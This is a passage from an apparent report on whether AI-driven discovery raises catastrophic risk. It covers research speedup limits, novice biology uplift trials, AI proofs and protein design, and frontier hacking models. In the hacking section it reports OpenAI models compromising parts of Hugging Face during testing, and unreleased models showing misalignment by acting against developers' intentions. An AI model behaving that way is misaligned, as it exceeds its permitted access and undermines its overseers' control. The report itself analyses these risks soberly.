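The slow steps also limit how much time AI can save. If thinking takes a fraction f of a project's time, and AI makes it s times faster, the whole project goes 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Suppose a ten-year project requires eight years of thinking and two of laboratory work. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, it takes about a month instead of eight years. The laboratory work still takes two years, so the whole project takes 2.08 years, which is about 4.8 times faster. If the project instead required two years of thinking and eight of laboratory work, it would still take just over eight years, or about 1.25 times faster. Even if the thinking took no time at all, the speedup would be only 5 times in the first case and 1.25 times in the second.

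The table shows how many times faster the whole project goes when AI makes thinking 100 times faster, depending on what happens to the physical work:

| Share of the project spent thinking | Physical work no faster | Physical work twice as fast | Physical work 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.9 | 18 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 9.3 | 36 |
| 95% | 17 | 29 | 69 |

When a project is mostly bench work, a modest speedup of that work saves more time than a huge speedup of the thinking. If thinking takes 20% of the time and bench work takes the rest, doubling the speed of the bench work makes the project 1.67 times faster, while thinking 100 times faster makes it only 1.25 times faster.

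These figures leave out the time people spend checking what AI tells them. According to Hall, 46% of the surveyed scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time on checking. In the ten-year project with eight years of thinking, AI saves 7.92 years. If checking takes a quarter of that, the project takes about four years instead of two, and the overall speed-up falls from 4.8 to about 2.5.

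But good ideas can reduce the number of experiments needed, and halving that number saves as much time as running each experiment twice as fast. When Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, he picked two candidates and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells, but two of the agent's did.

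This is one example, chosen by the company that makes the agent. A broader test gave less impressive results. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents received the evidence available at the time and chose what to do next. Each answer was graded on 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although tests with one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the laboratory's decision may not have been the best one available, so an agent with a better idea could have lost marks.

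### Trials with beginners in a real laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models that year with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It was still unclear whether a beginner could actually do the work with such a model's help.

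*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet, and the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working alone on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

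Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) who had only the internet. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

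The result is good evidence against a very large effect, but poor evidence that there was no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But it may also have understated the danger, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, whereas a determined attacker might put more effort into using the model.

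The result surprised most experts. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), says the trial led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But AI develops quickly. Companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running (METR, 2026), and by late 2026 its findings were more than a year old.

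*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalyzed the AI group's conversations and notebooks and gave a reason to expect a different result from newer models. One task required participants to choose the right components, which they could do on a computer, and then assemble them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right components, and only 12 of them (about 21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right components with the right method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%. Poor hands-on skill therefore explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. The AI had often given wrong advice, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

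AI gives beginners much more help when the whole task is on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks. CSIS cites another in which novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for producing a virus. The AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later test that found no material help. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Reflection's Beam model or its competitor Kimi K3. The test is weak evidence because the sample was too small for statistical significance, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

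More help in the laboratory would not necessarily raise the danger in proportion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. This makes sense if most people who got this help would fail at some other step or never attempt an attack.

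All of these trials tested beginners on methods that experts already knew. A dangerous discovery is more likely to come from experts attempting something new, and nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with them. A fair test of something new is hard to design, and METR's post points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than beginners. The best evidence for the claim that knowing how to make something is not enough to make it therefore comes from the people least likely to make a discovery.

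### Robots and human hands

Automated laboratories could speed up the physical work, and in some fields they already do. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots mix powders, bake them and measure the results, and an AI agent proposes the next experiments. The lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still decide what to investigate. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

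Speed has not made the A-Lab's conclusions reliable. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials in days. The paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

Biology experiments are harder to automate than heating powders in an oven. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automation works mostly for some chemistry experiments and is much harder with animals. Google DeepMind describes automated laboratories as expensive, early in development and suitable only for some fields. AI agents have begun to operate laboratory equipment, but *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), which introduced a test of autonomous laboratory work, found that existing agents fall short of full autonomy.

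A catastrophe may not require fully autonomous AI. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points to early cases in which AI directs the design of experiments and people do the physical work. It also notes that AI agents let experts test and improve far more designs than before. A skilled team with its own laboratory could benefit from AI long before robots can replace it.

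### The wider case for scepticism

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that new methods must first become useful products, and that people and organisations are then slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. To guard against misuse, they would rely less on making models safe and more on defences against the later steps needed to cause harm.

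Their argument is persuasive for the economy as a whole. A hospital cannot hand its wards over to AI without retraining staff, satisfying regulators and deciding who is liable for mistakes. But slow adoption by most organisations gives little protection if a single organisation that adopts AI quickly is enough to cause a catastrophe. That organisation would still have to complete the physical steps, so for a catastrophic discovery the argument depends mainly on how hard those steps are.

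In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research contributes less to economic growth than people commonly assume. They also think a researcher's job involves far more than abstract reasoning. An AI system that could do all of it could probably do most other jobs too, so they expect AI to spread widely through the economy before it takes over research. If they are right, a great deal of ordinary automation should happen before AI can take an invention from idea to finished product by itself.

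But economic value is a poor measure of danger. Nuclear weapons have done very little for economic growth, yet they changed the balance of power within a few years. AI progress since 2025 has also been too uneven to fit a steady spread through the economy. Hall writes that AI has solved open problems in mathematics but has not yet had a comparable effect in biology or chemistry. Erdil and Barnett's argument is therefore weakest for fields that consist mostly of abstract reasoning.

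Public alarm about AI grew in the autumn of 2026 after Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball replies that even arguing about the probability of extinction concedes too much. He thinks the AI industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand, and that journalists treat the people who build AI as the natural authorities on what it will do to the world.

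Ball's criticism cannot show that the danger is small, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who benefits from it. It does give a reason to ask which experts know about which steps. Someone who trains language models may know what the next model will be able to plan, but has no special knowledge of why a weapons factory takes five years to start production. In a separate article on viruses designed with AI, Ball does say it is right to worry, because an entirely new virus that could infect people might evade existing containment measures.

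### Where the objection holds

Mathematics needs almost no physical work, because a computer can check a formal proof. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's Aletheia system solved six of ten unpublished research problems within the week allowed. Cryptography is similar, and Anthropic and OpenAI needed no laboratory to find the weaknesses they announced in December 2026. To exploit such a weakness, an attacker would still need access to the encrypted messages or systems, and perhaps a lot of computing power. Those are much easier to get than enriched uranium, so the objection is weak here.

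In AI research, most experiments are computer programs, but they need chips and time to run. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for computers, thinking 100 times faster will only about double its pace. They might do better by designing experiments that need less computing. The leading developers already have the chips, staff and data, so the remaining obstacles only slow them down. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research.

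Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. Ordinary people can't get fissile material or an enrichment plant, but a state may already have both. CSIS cites a 2025 paper in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI may lower the technical and tacit barriers for states with scientific staff, industry or a civilian nuclear programme. Stepnogorsk shows that a state with a design, a factory and trained people can still take years to produce a weapon. The physical steps therefore delay states, and a rival may be able to use that time to prepare.

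How soon a discovery can be used depends on what it requires. If a navy found a better way to detect submarines in data that its sensors already collect, it might be able to use the method almost at once. If the method needed a new kind of sensor across an entire ocean, building and installing them could take years, and rivals might notice.

In biology, the strength of the objection depends on who is trying. For beginners, it held up well in 2025, but nobody has published a trial of similar size with the better models of 2026. It is much weaker for trained biologists with a working laboratory, because they already have most of what the beginners lacked. Even for them, making an organism unlike anything people have made before, such as mirror life, would take a long time, because much of the remaining work is laboratory work.

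## What has AI discovered so far, and was any of it dangerous?

In 2026, AI systems helped prove the most famous open conjecture in mathematics, solved hundreds of lesser-known problems and designed working proteins. To judge how much a result like these bears on catastrophic risk, it helps to ask whether it was new, how much people guided the work, how people checked it, and what it lets anyone do that they could not do before.

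Novelty matters because a model may only be repeating something from its training data. Guidance matters because it affects who could get a similar result. Few people could if a world expert has to steer the AI system for weeks, but anyone with access to the model could if a short prompt is enough. Checking matters because AI systems make convincing mistakes. What people can now do with a result bears most directly on danger, because an AI system can produce a new and certainly correct result with almost no help without enabling anyone to do anything new.

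### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and the community that maintains Lean's mathematical library certified it as correct the next day.

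The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function (points where the function equals zero) lie on a single line. If it is true, a fairly simple formula for counting primes is never far wrong. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a weaker OpenAI result from October, which rules out zeros in a quarter of the region where they might have been. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the October result limits the formula's error there to very roughly 10²¹, or about 5% of the total. The Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 2 trillion, or one prime in every 8 billion.

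A computer check can mislead if the proof is of a slightly different statement, relies on a hidden assumption or exploits a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers dealt with each possibility. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), of the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed his checks and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the original, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200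 times shorter, which he also confirmed.

Mathematicians are therefore certain that the proof is correct, but they don't yet understand it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long and still takes thirteen steps for granted.

It is harder to determine how much Alpöge contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge had seen two very different ideas work together in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to a similar situation involving the primes. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", making dozens of suggestions that astonished him. His timeline runs from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the finished result on 16 November. The AI critic Marcus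 (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof without a mathematician of Alpöge's talent.

An earlier attempt partly supports Marcus. Anthropic reports that Claude failed when staff asked it to try the Riemann hypothesis in August, though it found a different new result about the zeros along the way. The model may have improved between August and November, so this doesn't prove that Alpöge's guidance made the difference. The August result is also a small, harmless example of AI discovering something nobody had asked for. A developer that screens only people's requests would miss a dangerous discovery made the same way.

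The proof lets people do almost nothing new. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), mathematicians had already written hundreds of papers and books about what would follow if the hypothesis were true. Anyone who wanted to use one of those consequences, for good or ill, could have assumed the hypothesis and seen whether the method worked. For example, a standard test for whether a large number is prime uses randomly chosen numbers, and after 20 rounds it wrongly passes a non-prime less than once in a trillion times. The generalised version of the hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude also proved, makes it possible to choose the numbers beforehand and be certain of the result, but this hardly helps someone who needs a large prime, because the random test is already so reliable.

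### OpenAI's October proofs

OpenAI's mathematical results had been getting more ambitious since the spring. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The key ideas came from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics, which supports the argument that AI benefits from knowing many fields. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included new limits on how densely spheres can be packed. On 6 October, the company released papers, all produced by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems.

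One of these papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof, so a computer can check it. Another paper proves that L = BPL, meaning that a computer with very little memory gains no power from random choices. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) discussed the October proofs in *The Mathocalypse* the day after they appeared, when specialists had only begun to read them. He writes, though, that nobody had seriously doubted that L = BPL.

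The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles like colouring a map. Each rule links two countries, and the colour of one determines the colour the other must have. With enough colours, it is extremely hard to distinguish a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can be satisfied at once from one in which at most 1% can. The proof works by translating problems already known to be hard into puzzles of this kind. One consequence is a limit on how well fast methods can split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP, which few experts believe.

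Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code". She also found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. Human researchers were making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone as rumours of OpenAI's proof spread in September.

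People seem to have guided these proofs much less than the Riemann proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing power at the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues estimate that this cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. They also report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it claimed results on about 9% of them. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result rises to about $1,100 to $11,000. That is cheap for a problem that may have occupied specialists for decades, and it supports the case for "strip-mining" science in fields where a computer can check the answer. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't judge how much help the model had with the rest.

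The checking was also less thorough. By 10 October, 42% of the problems had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean version could have issues.

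People could already assume that L = BPL was true, as they could with the Riemann hypothesis. The Unique Games proof shows what fast methods can't do, so it gives an attacker nothing to build. Someone may be able to run a new algorithm, though, and the release included a faster method for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The method is the first to beat a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, but for a billion data points, the improvement Aaronson describes would save less than one part in a trillion of the work.

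A faster way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers on which AI systems do most of their calculation, might matter more. For a grid with n rows and columns, the number of steps in the new method grows as n^2.25, compared with about n^2.37 for the previous record-holding methods. For a grid with 10,000 rows, that would cut the steps by about two-thirds if both methods had the same fixed overhead. But the earlier methods had such large overheads that nobody used them in practice. If someone found a version without this problem, it could make AI cheaper to train and run.

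Mathematical discoveries can also be dangerous when people rely on a problem being hard, as they do in cryptography. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses.

### Physics calculations and new theories

In September, OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and weather forecasters use to describe flowing fluids. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations sometimes break down under extreme conditions. The result is about the equations rather than real water, which is made of molecules and follows the equations only approximately.

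*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on 50 physics research calculations with unpublished answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Several of its answers seemed wrong at first, but the human solutions turned out to contain mistakes. The problems cost under $3 each on average, or less than $150 in total. A world expert who spent a day on each would need ten working weeks.

Most of these answers were not discoveries, because the physicists who set the problems had already worked them out. Keeping them unpublished only made it hard for the model to look them up. People also decided what to calculate and checked the final answers. A model might get one answer right by faulty reasoning, but probably not 49 out of 50.

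AI is very good at well-defined calculations, in which someone has already chosen the theory, the situation and the quantity to work out, so there is one right answer. Finding a new theory is a different kind of task. By 1859, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. Some kept the theory and searched for an unseen planet that might be pulling on Mercury, but there was none. In 1915, Einstein explained the extra shift, about 43 arcseconds per century, with a theory in which mass curves space and time. Anyone who has his equations can now calculate the shift, but to find them, Einstein had to decide which of Newton's assumptions to abandon. Other scientists then had to test his theory with new observations, such as the bending of starlight during an eclipse.

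An AI system that shared the Castle Bravo scientists' assumption about lithium-7 would have made the same miscalculation. It would have needed to question that assumption to prevent the accident, and *TheoPhysEval* doesn't measure that ability.

Easy access to expert calculation could still help people who design weapons using known physics, though it would not give them a weapon based on a new principle. A state with a small team of physicists might gain more from it than one with thousands, because the small team is more likely to be limited by how much calculation it can do.

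### Proteins and viruses

AI has also designed molecules that do not exist in nature. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, which is how many modern drugs work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that designing one from scratch has usually taken months, and that Claude beat human experts on some targets. People chose the targets and wrote a long prompt. Claude then worked by itself and decided where on each target the protein should attach. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says the company included two targets from recent competitions so that Claude could not rely on successes it had already read about.

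Claude designed the new proteins using existing methods. Adaptyv Bio, a company that runs protein-design competitions, judged that Claude had matched or even surpassed experts at using openly available design tools, which are hard to operate. It also stressed that this is a long way from curing diseases. Claude mainly helps experts work faster and lets other people use tools they couldn't use before. This could help someone who wanted to design a harmful protein, but a protein binder can't copy itself or spread from person to person.

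Viruses can do both, so designing a whole viral genome is more worrying. In September 2025, King and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that 16 genomes designed with AI had produced working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors hope to use bacteriophages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. People guided the work closely, choosing a well-studied natural virus as the starting point, selecting which designs to make, and testing them on bacteria. They had also kept viruses that infect humans, animals or plants out of the AI model's training data.

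Of these results, this one comes closest to a catastrophic capability, because it shows that AI can help design a complete, working virus, though not that AI could design one that causes a pandemic. Researchers can quickly and safely test whether a bacteriophage kills bacteria in a dish and discard the designs that fail, but no comparably quick and safe test shows how well a new virus would spread among people. The main concern is that AI might become so good at predicting what a genome does that designers would need far fewer tests.

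### The dispute over the CRISPR-like system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to cut up the DNA of invading viruses, and scientists have adapted it to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately copying the work, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery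 on its own?* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

Two teams searching similar databases could also have found the same system independently. If they did, the enzymes are more likely to be real, but human researchers could make the discovery too, and the agents' main advantage was speed. If Anthropic's staff steered the agents towards the right kind of DNA, the result is weaker evidence of what AI can find by itself. If the agents had information from the Copenhagen team, they may have discovered very little. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

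It matters more for judging danger that nobody knows what the system does. Researchers first noticed the odd repeating DNA of the original CRISPR in 1987. Experiments showed in 2007 that it protects bacteria against viruses, and scientists turned it into a programmable cutting tool in 2012. Getting from the first observation to the tool took 25 years of work, most of it in laboratories. The September announcement was only the first step of a similar project, though AI might shorten such projects considerably.

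### Did any of these results bring a catastrophe closer?

AI now makes discoveries most reliably when someone has stated the problem precisely and a computer or a quick laboratory test can check the answer, as with proofs, algorithms and protein designs. Nobody has publicly shown an AI system that found a new law of nature, or that took an invention from the first idea to a working product without people doing much of the practical work.

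None of the results in mathematics or physics described here gives anyone a practical way to cause mass harm. The biological results bring that danger somewhat closer, mainly by making expert design work easier. Anthropic's assessment of its models also suggests that known weapons are a more immediate danger than new ones. *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company placed Fable 5.1, released in September, in category CB-1, meaning it could help someone with a basic technical background produce biological or chemical weapons. A separate category, CB-2, is for models that can replace human experts in creating new or heavily modified threats.

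The indirect effects could be larger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, compares the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That is below weapons grade, but the same process could enrich it further. In the remarks Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can test conclusively, including making AI better at building AI. Williams, however, considers the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

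The evidence partly supports both views. Success in mathematics is a good reason to expect progress in AI research, because much of that research also consists of problems with quick checks, such as whether a program runs faster or a model scores higher. It is a weaker reason to expect progress in virology, where a single experiment can take weeks. But AI is improving at some scientific work outside mathematics. Buntz describes a test of 70 computer-based research tasks contributed by scientists, on which Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, up from 24.7% for the previous version. These tasks require following a scientific procedure correctly, which is useful for research but isn't the same as discovering something.

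Generous and colleagues warned that the discoverers of the most dangerous results would try to keep them secret, so the public record may also leave these results out. The lack of a published dangerous discovery is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has made one.

AI's record so far is also a poor guide to the next year. Mowshowitz notes that as recently as July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. Williams reports that a panel of forecasters with strong track records gave only a 10% chance that, by the end of 2026, AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Six months before the Riemann proof, AI had only just solved its first fairly well-known mathematical problem.

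## What has AI hacking ability warned of?

AI models went from poor to expert at hacking in less than a year. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that the best models scored near zero on its hardest tasks until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. Those tasks require finding several flaws and combining them into a complete attack. The success rate of OpenAI's models in practice hacking contests rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. By spring 2026, models could find flaws in software that people use every day and combine them into complete attacks.

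### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit by morning. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, along with several dozen other findings.

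An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but rarely managed to exploit them, which made it more useful to defenders than to attackers. In one test, it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these exploits alone could not have taken over a real user's computer. But Mythos Preview could both develop exploits and link them into a complete attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this combination concerned Anthropic most.

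Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first. Its *Project Glasswing* names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale attacks with AI more likely that year. The company hoped the partners could repair the most important software before other models caught up.

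Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The free use can cover writing patches as well as finding flaws, but a program's maintainers still have to review each patch, and many of them are volunteers.

### OpenAI slows its own development

OpenAI went further four months later, on 7 August, when it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra and paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed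 the administration of the delay. OpenAI thus slowed its work and alerted a government, both steps that a break-glass threshold might require, although its framework called for only the first.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a wider slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company's two main reasons were the evidence about Astra and an incident in July in which its models, during testing, compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

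The pause was partial, as some training of Astra continued under the new security rules and OpenAI carried out smaller runs to check its safeguards. Of these safeguards, monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Fortune (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI has paused any part of AI development over safety concerns, but hacking was not the only concern. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their developers' intentions. A model that ignores its instructions can do more damage if it can also break into other computers.

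Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. But by early September, Fortune (2026) was reporting training pauses at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some people in the industry thought these were a response to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of four leading developers asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. So it is unclear whether OpenAI would have stopped training for two weeks only because a model crossed a test threshold.

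### More flaws than people can fix

By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published software flaws in 2026, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding only 442 of the year's flaws, about 0.5%, so restricting access to Mythos Preview could not have prevented the increase.

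AI doesn't explain the whole increase. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, more organisations can now issue the official identifiers that these totals count. As a result, some flaws that would once have gone unrecorded now appear in the statistics.

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, and that this share has stayed steady. At a steady share, twice as many published flaws means twice as many exploited ones. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited fewer than 700 of the flaws published in 2025 and about 1,400 of those published from January to mid-November 2026. Zero Day Clock does not calculate this share, partly because the change in who can issue identifiers affects only the count of published flaws.

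Google's threat researchers use a much narrower count, but they also found more exploitation. They counted 141 flaws that were both published and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Over the same eight months, the number of flaws published each month rose from 5,045 to 10,740.

The researchers attribute the rise in attacks mainly to faster use of known flaws rather than to an increase in new zero-days. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that flaws that are public but not yet patched everywhere cause a large share of real-world harm. Finding more flaws can therefore help attackers even when defenders find them first, because attackers can study every new patch. In July, though, a VulnCheck researcher still thought AI was helping people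 find flaws more than exploit them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws found with AI.

Repairs have lagged far behind discovery. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Carlini and colleagues say human experts checked the most severe reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming maintainers with false or trivial ones. The experts gave flaws exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases, which suggests that fewer human checks might be enough. Anthropic accepts that it may eventually have to relax the checks, and has promised to announce any change beforehand. But faster reporting would only increase the number of flaws waiting for a patch.

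### How long before everyone has the same ability

Restricting access to a model works only until somebody releases an equally good open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is as good at hacking as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

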